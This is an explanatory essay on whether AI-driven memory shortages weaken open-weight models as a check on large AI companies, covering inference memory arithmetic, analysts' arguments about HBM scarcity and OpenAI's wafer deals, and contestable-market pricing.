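# Whether hardware shortages weaken open AI models as a check on concentrated AI power

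## Open models, the memory they need, and the check they could provide

A large language model generates text by running calculations on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training it on huge amounts of text. An open-weight model, or open model, is one whose trained weights anyone can download and run. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, is available only through its owner's service. Many people who fear that a handful of companies will control the most capable AI put some of their hope in open models, because a developer cannot easily delete a copy from someone else's computer. But a copy is useless without a machine that can run it, and since 2025 the AI industry's demand for memory, storage and AI chips has made such machines scarce and expensive. People disagree about whether this shortage weakens open models as a limit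 on the large AI companies. The answer depends on technical facts about running a model and on what it takes for one product to limit the seller of another.

### What counts as open

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code that others would need to replicate or study the model. Few well-known models include all of this. Mozilla's survey *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases includes the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Some releases fall in between, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron models, which come with much but not all of the data behind them. For people who want to leave a provider, the weights matter most, because they need to run a model but don't need to rebuild it.

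Developers can also attach conditions to models that anyone can download. Some use standard permissive licences, which let anyone use, modify and sell the model, as Alibaba does for Qwen and Google does for Gemma 4. Others write their own terms. Lambert points to Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, whose licence requires companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement once they pass a $20 million threshold. In its terms for the first three Gemma generations, Google reserved a right to restrict use remotely. Courts have not tested most of these clauses.

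Running a trained model to get answers is called inference, and anyone who does it needs enough memory for the model. A person might run one on a gaming PC, and a firm might run one on an office server for its own staff. A host is a company that runs open models on data-centre hardware and sells access by the token, the unit of text a model reads and writes (roughly three quarters of an English word).

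### Why memory decides what a machine can run

A computer that runs a model has to keep the parameters somewhere it can read them very quickly, and it also has to keep notes on the conversation so far. So, roughly:

*memory needed = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory*

Developers commonly publish parameters at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. Quantization means storing them with fewer bits, with some loss of accuracy. At 4 bits, each parameter takes half a byte, so the model shrinks to about a quarter of its published size.

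Most of the working memory is the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation so that the machine doesn't have to recompute them each time it adds a word. *llm throughput upper bounds*, a technical derivation of these limits, uses the example of a conventional 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. The weights occupy 18 GB, the software another 6 GB, and the cache 0.26 GB for every thousand tokens. A short chat therefore adds little, but 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, add 26 GB, more than the weights. Newer designs can use less memory. For example, in Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released in August 2026, only 16 of the 64 layers keep a conventional cache, according to *Qwen3.8-27B requirements* (Popular AI, 2026).

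Capacity settles whether a model runs at all. Speed depends on bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver each second. To produce one token, the machine reads the parameters from memory, does a little arithmetic with each, and then starts over for the next token. The Belgian chip research institute imec explains in imec's *What is your GPU* why the reading is the slow part: the calculation barely reuses any byte it fetches, so the processor spends most of its time waiting. The notes to an online tool, the *local llm speed calculator*, turn this into a rule for a single user:

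*top speed = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token*

Generating each token requires reading the cache as well as the weights, so the model slows down as a conversation gets longer. On a machine with 800 GB/s of bandwidth, the 32-billion-parameter model above could reach about 44 tokens a second at the start of a conversation but only about 18 once the cache has grown to 26 GB.

### A worked example

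Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters and is a dense model, meaning it uses all of them to produce each token. At 4 bits (0.5 bytes) per parameter, they take up 13.5 GB of memory, and the machine reads all 13.5 GB for each token.

The DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work with 128 GB of memory, could run it. NVIDIA, its maker, gives its memory bandwidth as 273 GB/s. Dividing by 13.5 gives a ceiling of about 20 tokens a second, somewhat faster than most people read. The RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, has only 32 GB, but that memory is much faster. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition* lists 28 gigabits a second on each of 512 data lines, which comes to 1,792 GB/s and a ceiling of about 130 tokens a second.

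The actual file is larger than the formula predicts. Popular AI lists it at 17.1 GB in a common 4-bit format, or about five bits per parameter on average, because such formats keep some parts of the model at higher precision. The larger size lowers the ceilings to about 16 and 105 tokens a second. It leaves about 15 GB free on the RTX 5090 for the conversation and the software, and the file does not fit on a 16 GB card.

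Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026 as its first open-weight model, is at the other end of the range. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it stores all 1.1 trillion of its parameters but uses only 55 billion of them for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, the formula gives 550 GB to store and about 27 GB to read per token.

| Model and precision | Memory for parameters | Read per token | Ceiling on DGX Spark (128 GB) | Ceiling on RTX 5090 (32 GB) |
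|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, exactly 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 13.5 GB | 20 tokens/s | 133 tokens/s |
| Qwen3.8-27B, common 4-bit file | 17.1 GB | 17.1 GB | 16 tokens/s | 105 tokens/s |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 16 bits | 54.7 GB | 54.7 GB | 5 tokens/s | does not fit |
| Ergo, exactly 4 bits | 550 GB | 27 GB | does not fit | does not fit |

The obstacle to running Ergo on a desktop machine is memory capacity. The 4-bit download is 626 GB, according to TrustList's *Ergo* (2026), so holding it in graphics memory would take twenty RTX 5090s, before allowing any memory for the conversation. If a machine with the DGX Spark's bandwidth could hold the model, it could produce about ten tokens a second, which is slow but tolerable for chat.

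When a model is too large for the graphics card's memory, the software can put the rest in the computer's ordinary memory and, as a last resort, stream parameters from the solid-state drive, but the model then runs more slowly. A typical new PC with two modules of DDR5-5600 memory has a bandwidth of about 90 GB/s, enough for six or seven tokens a second on the 27-billion-parameter model, which takes up 13.5 GB. A fast drive delivers perhaps 14 GB/s, enough for one token a second on that model and one every two seconds on Ergo.

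### How far to trust the ceilings

For a dense model on one graphics card, the formula gives speeds close to those people measure. In *decode phase memory bandwidth*, Thor gives the example of a model with 14 GB of weights on an older card with 936 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The formula gives 67 tokens a second, and the card reaches 60 to 65, a small gap that Thor attributes to software overhead.

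The formula's ceiling can be much looser elsewhere. The web development firm Caktus runs a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters on an RTX 5090, at about 4.5 bits per parameter. By the formula, that card could produce around 1,000 tokens a second. *How Caktus Runs and Uses Local Models* (McNulty and Copeland, 2026) reports 200 to 250, with the card's power turned down. When a model reads so little per token, arithmetic and software presumably limit its speed more than memory does. Speeds can also exceed the ceiling, which assumes one token per pass through the weights. Some models, including Qwen3.8-27B, can guess several tokens ahead and check the guesses in a single pass. Software support for this is uneven. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* describes tests on several machines in which some of the programs could not do it in the memory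 available.

The formula also covers only one user, and a host has thousands. Serving several people at once is more efficient because the machine can read the weights once for all of them, although each person still needs their own cache, as imec notes. With 10,000 tokens of conversation per person, the 32-billion-parameter model on the 800 GB/s machine gives one user about 39 tokens a second. Ten users get about 18 each, or 180 in all, so the machine produces nearly five times as much text, but each user waits about twice as long for it.

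This is why *llm performance upper bounds* treats fitting a model in memory, serving one person quickly and serving many people acceptably as separate questions. A machine can have enough memory to hold a model and still be unable to serve many people acceptably. A host also has to split very large models across many chips that must wait for one another. *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) therefore includes the delay between chips in its performance model, alongside arithmetic speed, bandwidth and capacity. It also describes a trade-off between the speed each user sees and the number of tokens a system produces per dollar or per watt.

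### Three kinds of memory

DRAM is the working memory of computers, phones and servers, and it loses its contents when the power goes off. The DGX Spark uses a low-power type that is also common in phones, while the RTX 5090 uses a faster type designed for graphics cards. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast option for data centres, is DRAM that manufacturers stack in layers and place right beside an accelerator, a chip built for AI arithmetic. ApX Machine Learning's *gpu memory hierarchy hbm* lists a memory bandwidth of 3,350 GB/s for NVIDIA's H100 accelerator and 1,008 GB/s for the RTX 4090, a consumer card of the same generation. HBM takes up more factory capacity per gigabyte than ordinary DRAM, so making more of it leaves less capacity for other DRAM. NAND flash is the storage in solid-state drives and phones. It keeps its contents without power and costs much less per gigabyte than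 DRAM but is far slower, so it stores a downloaded model until someone loads it.

Prices of ordinary DRAM and NAND flash have risen several-fold since autumn 2025. The main cause is demand from AI data centres.

### What it means to be a check

Concentration here means that a few companies hold most of the supply of the most capable models and the data-centre hardware they run on, both of which many others need. A check on concentration is a usable alternative that limits what a dominant provider can charge, refuse or impose.

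An AI provider might raise its prices, refuse to serve a customer, a country or a purpose, or impose conditions, such as limiting use, keeping the customer's data, or retiring a model that the customer has built a product around. Customers with a workable alternative can respond to any of these by leaving. Because the provider knows this, an alternative can influence its behavior even if few customers ever switch.

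Customers will accept a more expensive closed model as long as the extra cost is less than the trouble of switching plus the value of the closed model's better quality. Anything that makes the alternative more expensive therefore lets the closed provider charge more. Higher memory prices could have this effect, and so could a wider gap in quality. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts that gap at 93 days at the start of December 2026. Price matters less when a provider refuses service. A hospital that has lost access to a closed model mostly wants to know whether it can get a substitute at all, and it may be willing to pay a good deal for one.

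People support open models for many reasons, and Lambert lists concern about concentrated power as only one. Others want to study the models, believe in an older ideal of software freedom, or have a commercial interest in cheaper AI. Open models could serve all of those other purposes well and still be a poor check on concentrated power.

### Two routes to an alternative

The first route is local inference, which means running a model on hardware the user owns, such as a PC, a workstation or an office server. Caktus, a small firm that took this route, bought a workstation in May 2026. It has two graphics cards, one with 96 GB of memory and one with 32 GB. The larger card runs Qwen3.8-27B for planning and long tasks, and the smaller one runs the mixture-of-experts model for everyday coding. McNulty and Copeland say that client code and data stay on the firm's own network, which matters because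 some of its clients rule out third-party cloud AI. They also wanted to depend less on other companies' policies, rate limits and price changes. They acknowledge that the machine and its upkeep add overhead and would not suit everyone.

Local inference can require only a phone. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who diagnose sick cassava plants without a mobile connection, because the model runs on the phone itself. The largest models are much harder to run locally. According to Amazon (2026), customers like the control that open weights give them, since they can run a model on their own machines or adapt it to their own data. Amazon has an interest in saying so, and a model that needs 626 GB requires a server with several data-centre accelerators, not an ordinary office PC. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), said it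 was unclear how easily firms could run Ergo themselves at first.

The second route is competition among hosts. Anyone can download an open model, so any company with suitable hardware can sell access to it, even in competition with the developer. Two days after Ergo's release, the price tracker *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine offers from seven companies, including Amazon. Six of the nine charged $1 per million tokens read and $3 per million written, and InferenceNet charged 10% less. That is little price competition, though two days is very early to look for it. More important for customers, six other companies could take over if Amazon raised its price or turned customers away. With a closed model, other companies could do this only if the owner agreed.

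A good deal of AI use already goes through companies that host open models. Mozilla reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models by tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts, were open. Seven of the eight came from Chinese developers. The figures leave out everyone who buys directly from a closed provider, so they are a poor guide to the market as a whole.

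A firm that runs an open model on its own machine needs nobody's permission to keep working, and its data stays in the building. A customer of a hosting company still depends on a supplier that can see its data, set terms and go out of business, but the customer is protected by being able to switch to another host. That requires several hosts, and a clause like the one in Kimi K3's licence can reduce their number without affecting hobbyists.

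They also depend on different hardware. A person or a small firm buys memory, graphics cards and drives at retail, competing with gamers and office buyers. A host needs accelerators with HBM and servers full of DRAM, which it buys in bulk or rents, often from one of the large cloud companies that own most of the rentable data-centre capacity. Hosts may still be able to serve a model cheaply during a shortage that prices hobbyists out of a new machine to run it, and a shortage of accelerators could limit hosts without affecting a workstation that a firm already owns.

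## The argument that scarce memory strengthens the large AI companies

The shortage raises costs for the large AI companies as well as for hobbyists and small hosts. But some writers expect the large companies to gain from it, because they can outbid everyone else and because people who cannot afford their own hardware have to rent it. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, gives a detailed version of this argument in *Thin Is In* (2026), an essay in his newsletter, Stratechery.

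### Why work moves to the data centre

Thompson starts from the old distinction in computing between thin and thick clients. A thin client, such as a 1970s mainframe terminal, mostly displays results while a computer somewhere else does the work. A thick client, such as a PC, does the work itself. In the 1990s Sun Microsystems tried to bring thin clients back with a cheap "network computer" that fetched its programs from a server. But PC prices fell so quickly that buyers soon had little reason to want one, and Windows was already dominant.

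Thompson thinks AI has revived the thin client. A chatbot needs only a text box and an internet connection, and its answers are about as good on the cheapest Android phone as on an expensive PC. Agents, which carry out whole tasks by themselves, need even less from the device because the user sees only the request and the result.

He then explains why AI work goes to large data centres. Computing power is not yet good enough for much of what people want from AI, so work goes wherever the computing is best. Larger models give better results, as does more context (the text and notes a model can take into account). Both take up memory, so "workloads will flow to wherever there is the most memory available". The equipment is also so expensive that sharing it among millions of users, who keep it busy, is far more economical than each user owning some.

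Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same point about sharing on a podcast in late October 2026. He said that with DRAM so scarce, it is "quite terrible" for everyone to keep some in a computer that uses it 5% of the time. Sozinov notes in *"Quite terrible": Sam Altman says PCs waste the world's limited DRAM supply* that this position suits OpenAI's business and ignores that people also need memory for gaming and everyday work. After a backlash, Altman said that people had taken him out of context and that he wanted enough memory for everyone, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman backpedals on controversial RAM comments*.

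Altman is right that shared memory produces more text per gigabyte. If the 5% figure is accurate, a gigabyte in constant use could do up to twenty times as much work as one in a home PC. But he leaves out that people with their own memory can stop paying OpenAI, even if that memory is often idle.

### Expensive memory and lasting habits

Thompson's argument so far would hold even if memory were cheap. The shortage matters because he thinks that, to compete, local inference would need some combination of smaller models that are good enough, a breakthrough in handling context, and "lots and lots of memory", which the shift of production towards HBM has made expensive. He was already sceptical of local inference because of its performance, and he adds that "the memory crunch is going to make it uneconomical for the foreseeable future".

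He adds that people can easily put off buying new hardware. Sony is reportedly considering delaying its next PlayStation to 2028 or 2029, which he takes as a sign that the current console is good enough, and he thinks the same is true of PCs and phones. This supports his argument more than he spells out, because a five-year-old laptop that is fine for email and spreadsheets probably has only 8 or 16 GB of memory, too little for a model like Qwen3.8-27B. If people keep their old machines because new ones cost too much, the number of homes and offices that could run a good open model grows slowly, even while the models improve.

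Finally, Thompson writes that by the time local inference becomes viable, "path dependency" may already have moved many workflows to the data centre. Path dependency means that earlier choices constrain later ones. A firm that spends these years connecting its files, approvals and staff training to a remote AI service would have to redo some of that work to bring the AI in-house, and cheaper memory would not cover the labour cost.

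This is plausible, but Thompson offers no evidence for it, and his own history contains a counterexample. Offices had built their work around mainframes and terminals for years before the PC arrived, yet thick clients were dominant by the 1980s. A big enough fall in the price of local computing can overcome habits. Thompson also says only that habits "may" have moved by then, and he expects the transition to be slow because an open-ended text prompt is a poor replacement for a well-designed button.

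### Locked-up memory as a moat

Thompson's argument is about where models run, not who owns them. Independent hosts also run open models in data centres and can spread the cost of their machines over many users. The shortage therefore favours the owners of closed models in particular only if those owners have better access to hardware than the hosts do.

Sha Rabii (2026), in *AI's memory chip shortage is quietly taxing the entire economy*, a March commentary in Fortune, argues that scarce memory strengthens the large AI companies. A silicon wafer (the disc that chips are cut from) yields about three times as much ordinary DRAM as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and HBM takes longer to make. Manufacturers still prefer to make HBM because it sells at premium prices and comes with large guaranteed orders. AI firms had already reserved the supply well into 2027. When a handful of the largest cloud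 companies lock it up, Rabii writes, "it functions as a moat." He argues that startups and other businesses pay more for hardware and get less access to advanced AI, while companies that can afford to stockpile chips build a lead that may become impossible to reverse. He says the industry's talk of open models is increasingly disconnected from these conditions.

Rabii is president and co-founder of Majestic Labs, a company that designs memory systems. He ends by calling for AI systems to be designed around ordinary DRAM instead of HBM, which sounds like the kind of product his company would sell. Some of his figures are also chosen to make HBM look bad. He says that one HBM stack holds 24 GB, about 1% of what today's workloads need, but NVIDIA's B200 accelerator carries eight stacks. If AI companies took his advice, they would compete more directly for the kind of memory used in PCs, although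 each wafer would yield more of it than of HBM.

He was right that HBM would stay scarce. *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) reports that Samsung has sold all the HBM it will make in 2027, and that SK hynix, the other large Korean manufacturer, says its production through 2029 is effectively accounted for, counting both firm contracts and volumes still under negotiation. SK hynix's customers are asking for more than twice what it can supply. The market research firm TrendForce expects the average selling price of HBM to rise 121% in 2027, partly because a larger share will be a newer, more expensive type.

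These figures don't show who ends up with the memory. Accelerator makers such as NVIDIA sell their chips, with the HBM included, to many customers, some of which are hosts. So "sold out" does not by itself mean that a few AI companies have all the memory.

The shortage also limits the large companies it is supposed to protect. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused new sign-ups for its most expensive ChatGPT plan in September because demand exceeded capacity, and that Microsoft also has more demand for AI infrastructure than it can meet. A company with more demand than capacity can charge more, which fits Rabii's argument, but it also turns customers away, and some of them will try alternatives.

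### The claim that OpenAI is over-buying

Claire Burch, a research associate at the investment firm Contrary, makes a much stronger claim in *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (2026). She calculates that OpenAI plans to buy several times more memory than it needs and suggests that it may be doing so to stop people from running AI on their own devices.

The claim starts from an announcement in October 2025 about Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. Samsung and SK hynix, which together had about 64% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, were to supply the programme with memory, and the figure in the announcement was 900,000 wafers a month. Burch treats this as a purchase and assumes that it lasts for a year:

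*900,000 wafers × 12 months = 10.8 million wafers*

She then works out how much memory a 10-gigawatt Stargate would need if OpenAI filled it with NVIDIA's GB200 boards. A rack of 36 boards draws about 120 kilowatts, so 10 gigawatts could power around 83,000 racks, or 3 million boards. Each board has two GPUs and one ordinary processor. The HBM takes about 15% of a wafer per GPU, or 30% per board, and the processor's 480 GB of low-power memory takes another 20%, so each board needs about half a wafer.

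At this point the appendix contains a mistake. Burch multiplies the half-wafer by 6 million, which is the number of GPUs, when it is the requirement for a whole board and there are only 3 million of those. She gets 3 million wafers, but her own inputs give 1.5 million:

*3 million boards × 0.5 wafers = 1.5 million wafers*

The correction helps her argument, because OpenAI would need only 14% of the wafers it was buying, rather than the 28% implied by the published figure.

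| Basis of the estimate | Memory wafers |
|---|---|
| Burch's published need (6 million × 0.5) | 3.0 million |
| Her inputs, multiplied by boards (3 million × 0.5) | 1.5 million |
| The same, with NVIDIA's estimate of 4 to 5 million GPUs for Stargate | 1.0 to 1.25 million |
| The same need per gigawatt, for 26 gigawatts | 3.9 million |
| 900,000 wafers a month for one year | 10.8 million |

The 26 gigawatts in the table are the sum of the plans that OpenAI announced in autumn 2025 for chips from NVIDIA (10), AMD (6) and Broadcom (10). That row is rough, because the chips carry different amounts of memory. Burch's method also undercounts, since it leaves out every server that isn't a GB200 board, and newer accelerators carry more memory than the B200. But only a very large undercount could close the gap. At her rate, 10.8 million wafers a year would equip 72 gigawatts of new data centres annually,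 so she is right that this is far too many wafers for the data centres OpenAI had announced.

### What became of the deals with Samsung and SK hynix

The estimate is weak because OpenAI had not bought the 10.8 million wafers it relies on. OpenAI (2025) said that Samsung and SK hynix "plan to scale up production" and were "targeting" 900,000 wafer starts a month, but gave no purchase volume, price or length of contract. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reported at the time that Altman had signed a letter of intent for as many as 900,000 wafers a month. TrendForce's *OpenAI's Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output* called the agreements preliminary and said that demand could reach that level. The 40% in its title is the source of the common claim that OpenAI took 40% of the world's memory.

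Burch knew about some of this uncertainty. She quotes a South Korean presidential adviser, Kim Yong-beom, who said that OpenAI was seeking to order 900,000 wafers "in 2029", and she says the manufacturers probably could not supply 900,000 a month until about then. According to her article, Samsung could make about 680,000 wafers a month in February 2026 and SK hynix about 620,000. Supplying OpenAI with 900,000 a month would have taken 69% of their combined output and left about 400,000 for everyone else. She calls the one-year assumption conservative because purchases could run for longer, but that holds only if OpenAI buys at that rate at all.

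A year later, there is still little sign that they have. Jie describes the 900,000 as a production target and "not a binding order". The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM* says that the letters created no enforceable obligation to buy or deliver any chips. OpenAI's plan for 10 gigawatts of NVIDIA systems was not binding at first either. Two months after the announcement, NVIDIA's finance chief said that the plan was still at the letter-of-intent stage, Fortune (2025) reported.

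Altman went back to Seoul at the end of October 2026, met about 50 Samsung executives and had lunch with the chairman of SK Group, SK hynix's parent. Jie presents securing enough memory as one of Altman's two main problems, along with raising money. TechRadar reported on 6 November that nobody had announced a new memory deal. OpenAI's partnership with Samsung has grown outside memory. In September OpenAI said that the two companies were jointly developing and producing next-generation chips. *OpenAI's deeper Samsung tie-up lands on a foundry that is running out* (Hsiao, 2026) treats this work as business for Samsung's logic divisions, which make processors rather than memory.

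None of these accounts gives a figure for how much memory OpenAI has bought. It may have large undisclosed contracts, and some of SK hynix's commitments through 2029 may be to OpenAI. But OpenAI's visit to Seoul in 2026 would be odd if it had already secured two-fifths of the world's DRAM in 2025.

### Forward buying or intent

Burch calls "aggressive forward positioning" the most straightforward explanation for the gap, meaning that OpenAI was reserving memory ahead of future needs. She offers the deliberate version as a "sharper interpretation" and bases it on motive. AI companies earn much of their money from inference. She cites an estimate that inference uses about as much computing as training, so companies could be left with a lot of idle equipment if users ran models at home. She also quotes the head of the AI search company Perplexity, who considers on-device AI the biggest threat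 to data centres.

The motive is real, but she has no document, leak or statement that links it to a purchase. Her evidence for intent is the size of the surplus, which mostly disappears because the 900,000 figure is a target. Altman's podcast remark shows that he would like more of the world's DRAM to be in data centres, but it is almost no evidence of a scheme.

The scheme would also be strange because OpenAI would pay for the hoarding, while Anthropic and Google would benefit just as much from weaker local models. Hoarding would also raise the price of the memory that OpenAI itself needs. Burch writes that the largest model an ordinary consumer device can run may have 3 to 4 billion parameters, which makes home users a minor threat for now. She is probably too pessimistic, since a gaming PC can run much larger models, but most people don't own one.

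A customer might name an enormous figure in a non-binding letter for a more ordinary reason than hoarding. Memory makers are slow to build factories, and making future demand look large could encourage them to build. OpenAI said the partnerships would focus on increasing the supply of advanced memory. If that works, memory will become more plentiful, which is the opposite of what a hoarder would want.

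The letters may still have made the shortage worse by alarming other buyers. The Deep Dive notes that contract prices surged afterwards. But the letters cannot have started the shortage. By Burch's own account, Sandisk raised its prices by 10% in early September 2025 and Micron raised its by 30% within two weeks, both before OpenAI's announcement on 1 October.

Contrary's business is another reason for some caution. It is a registered investment adviser, and it discloses that its clients may hold positions in the companies it writes about. An article arguing that the shortage is durable and possibly deliberate is good news for holders of memory stocks, which Burch says had risen 160% since September 2025. That doesn't show that anyone slanted the estimate, and Burch published the inputs, so readers can find the multiplication error.

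### What the view needs to be true

The shortage could strengthen the large AI companies without anyone planning it. Thompson's argument doesn't involve intent, and neither does Rabii's.

The argument assumes that local inference was a serious alternative to remote services. If most people would have used a remote service even with cheap memory, as Thompson's points about performance and sharing suggest, then the shortage has removed an option that few of them wanted. It would still hurt the minority who cannot send their data to anyone else, and the large companies would gain a little from knowing that fewer customers could leave. The stronger Thompson's general case for data centres is, the less of the large companies' advantage he can attribute to memory prices.

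The argument also holds only if the shortage lasts long enough for businesses to reorganise around remote AI, and if shared machines save most customers enough money that they will give up control and privacy.

The argument works only if the habits customers form in the meantime tie them to a particular company. Thompson's essay contains an argument against his own conclusion, or at least against using it to predict concentration. He quotes Nicolas Bustamante, who writes about business software and argues that when people work by typing plain language, the years they spent learning a program's interface become worthless and the cost of switching "dissolves". That would apply to AI services as well, since an employee who types requests to ChatGPT can type the same requests to an open model at another company. Agents are probably harder to move, because a firm may have connected them to its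 internal systems and built up months of stored context inside one provider's product.

The argument also requires that hosts of open models have a harder time getting hardware than the owners of closed ones. If hosts can buy or rent accelerators on similar terms, the shortage moves AI work from people's own machines to data centres, but customers can still choose who runs the model.

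## The argument that open models keep their force despite the shortage

Some people accept that memory is scarce and still expect open models to restrain the large AI companies. Some of them think home and office machines will keep getting better at running AI, so the shortage only slows that improvement. Others think home machines hardly matter, because hosts can sell access to an open model to anyone with an internet connection, and closed providers have to compete with those hosts on price.

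### Better models for the same memory

*The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* (Ackerman, 2026) gives three reasons why running AI at home has become practical. Manufacturers now sell PCs built for it, including laptops with up to 128 GB of memory. Agent software lets models operate a computer, where people once used them only to chat. And the models that fit on such machines are getting close to cloud models for everyday jobs like coding and managing a calendar. Ackerman admits that the laptops can cost up to $6,000. He is a technology reviewer who wrote the piece after an NVIDIA press event, and he also writes for Micro Center, a retailer that sells this kind of hardware.

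Much larger models can now run on desktop computers too, though they need a lot of memory. In October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and runs on two of Apple's Mac Studio desktops, according to the analyst Nick Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*. At 4 bits per parameter the weights take up 408 GB, about the combined memory of fifty basic laptops.

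The most careful evidence on this side comes from Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2026), in *Personal AI, On Personal Devices*. They first replaced Claude Opus 4.6 in existing agent software with Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough for a gaming PC, and accuracy fell by 25 to 39 percentage points. They put much of the loss down to the software, whose developers had designed the prompts, tool descriptions and settings around a cloud model. So they built OpenJarvis, which can change all of these parts together. A strong cloud model reads the records of failed tasks and proposes changes, and the system keeps a change only if it fixes those failures without making other tasks much worse. The finished setup runs entirely on the user's machine. Across eight tests, the best local setups came within 3.2 points of the best cloud model on average.

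Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report that a query costs about 800 times less when run locally than in the cloud. But they count local inference as free and report hardware and electricity separately, so the figure would stay the same even if memory doubled in price. Their method also needs a cloud model for the tuning, so users still depend on a large AI company until the tuning is done. Two of the thirteen researchers work at Lambda, which rents out GPUs and would probably prefer people to stay in the cloud.

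Better models and better software cost nothing to someone who already owns a machine. The shortage raises the price of the next workstation, but a firm that bought one last year can load this year's model onto it. For new buyers, the arithmetic is roughly:

*memory cost of a task = price per gigabyte × gigabytes the task needs*

If memory triples in price but a new model does the same job in a third of the memory, the buyer pays the same as before. The price may also fall again, because in the industry's many past booms, high prices have tended to fund the new factories that ended them. Khaliq, in *Life At The Edge*, makes the broader historical claim that computing "that is centralized and expensive will become diffuse and cheap".

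Thompson already grants that local computing could make a comeback, partly because the user pays only for electricity. He would probably reply that cloud models will keep improving, so a home model that matches last year's cloud model has to compete with this year's. He would also repeat his point about lasting habits. In a later essay, he writes that people tend to stay with the agent software they start with, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

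Whether this reply works depends on the customer. A clinic that wants its letters summarised needs a model that is good enough, and a local model that meets that standard still meets it when cloud models improve. A software company whose rivals use the best model available needs better models as theirs improve. The case for local inference therefore requires a lot of work like the clinic's. It also requires developers to keep releasing small models, and the memory those models need to fall faster than memory prices rise, at least until the shortage ends.

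### Why home machines may not matter

Patience states the other argument, that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price". Mozilla is its most enthusiastic advocate. It reported in September that the best open model was three points behind the best closed model on a widely used index, at 60% of the price. It compares the situation to the browser market, where an open alternative kept one company from controlling how people reached the web. Mozilla has a stake in this, since it makes open-source AI tools and invests in technology companies.

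Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, support the premise of the hosting argument more than its conclusion. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, they find that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI as in the one before. They also report that one host, Fireworks, processes 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. But they dismiss as "FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt) the worry that models will become a commodity, with disastrous results for the closed companies' margins, and think the outlook for those companies is better than it first appears.

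The economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo also accept this conclusion in *Three theses on AI value capture*. They call open models a "competitive fringe" that limits how far the leading companies can raise prices, because a customer can switch providers by editing a configuration file. They compare MiniMax M2.5, an open Chinese model priced at $1.15 per million output tokens, with Claude Opus 4.6 at $25. Customers have a cheaper alternative, but Anthropic could still find buyers while charging about 22 times as much.

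### Contestable markets

According to a well-known theory, a competitor can restrain a seller without taking its customers. William Baumol developed the theory with John Panzar and Robert Willig and set it out in *Contestable Markets* (1982). A market is perfectly contestable if any firm can enter freely and leave without cost. Entry can be expensive and still count as free, as long as the newcomer's technology is at least as good as the existing seller's, customers don't think its product is worse, and it can get its money back when it leaves.

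In such a market even a monopolist cannot overcharge, because another firm could enter, undercut it slightly, collect the profit and leave when the monopolist responds. Baumol calls this hit-and-run entry. To prevent it, the monopolist keeps its price low enough that entering would not be profitable. Baumol acknowledged that real markets are rarely like this and offered the theory mainly as a benchmark.

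Sunk costs, which a firm cannot recover when it leaves, weaken the threat. Suppose a host spends $10 million on hardware to compete with a closed provider, and expects to sell 5 million jobs before the provider cuts its price. If the hardware then has no resale value, the host needs to earn $2 a job above its running costs to break even:

*$10 million ÷ 5 million jobs = $2 per job*

So the closed provider can charge up to $2 above those running costs without attracting a competitor. If the host could resell the hardware for $8 million, only $2 million would be sunk and that margin would shrink to 40 cents.

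Martin Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, applies this theory to AI and concedes that it fits badly, because training a leading model costs a great deal and nobody can resell the effort. But a host doesn't have to train anything, because someone else has already paid for that. It only needs machines, which it can use for any model. A host that already serves ten open models can add an eleventh in days and drop it just as quickly, which is about as close to hit-and-run entry as real businesses get.

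The shortage makes hardware more expensive to buy but also easier to resell. Garicano and Saa-Requejo note that rental prices have been rising even for older NVIDIA chips. A host that buys now and leaves the market next year may lose little, unless the shortage ends in the meantime and the value of its machines falls sharply.

Getting the machines at all may be harder. Kimi K3 needs at least eight servers with eight GPUs each, according to NeuronFeed, a news site summarising Mozilla's findings. Garicano and Saa-Requejo point out that NVIDIA and the large cloud companies hold multi-year contracts for chips and memory that newcomers cannot quickly match. This is in tension with their own claim about the competitive fringe, because the threat of entry comes from firms that already have accelerators or can rent them, and a shortage reduces the number of such firms.

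### How high a closed provider can price

Hosts of open models do not make a perfectly contestable market, because customers often do think the open model is worse and switching takes some effort. So the closed provider can charge more than the open price, up to a limit:

*price ceiling = open model's price + value of the closed model's better work + cost of switching*

At launch, Kimi K3 cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, so a job that involved reading a million tokens and writing 200,000 cost $6. The same job cost $11 on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model then priced at $5 and $30. Suppose that Sol's better work saves the customer $3 of staff time per job and that switching takes $1 of effort per job. These two figures are invented, as is the hardware share below. They put the ceiling on the price of the job at $10, so at $11 OpenAI loses this customer.

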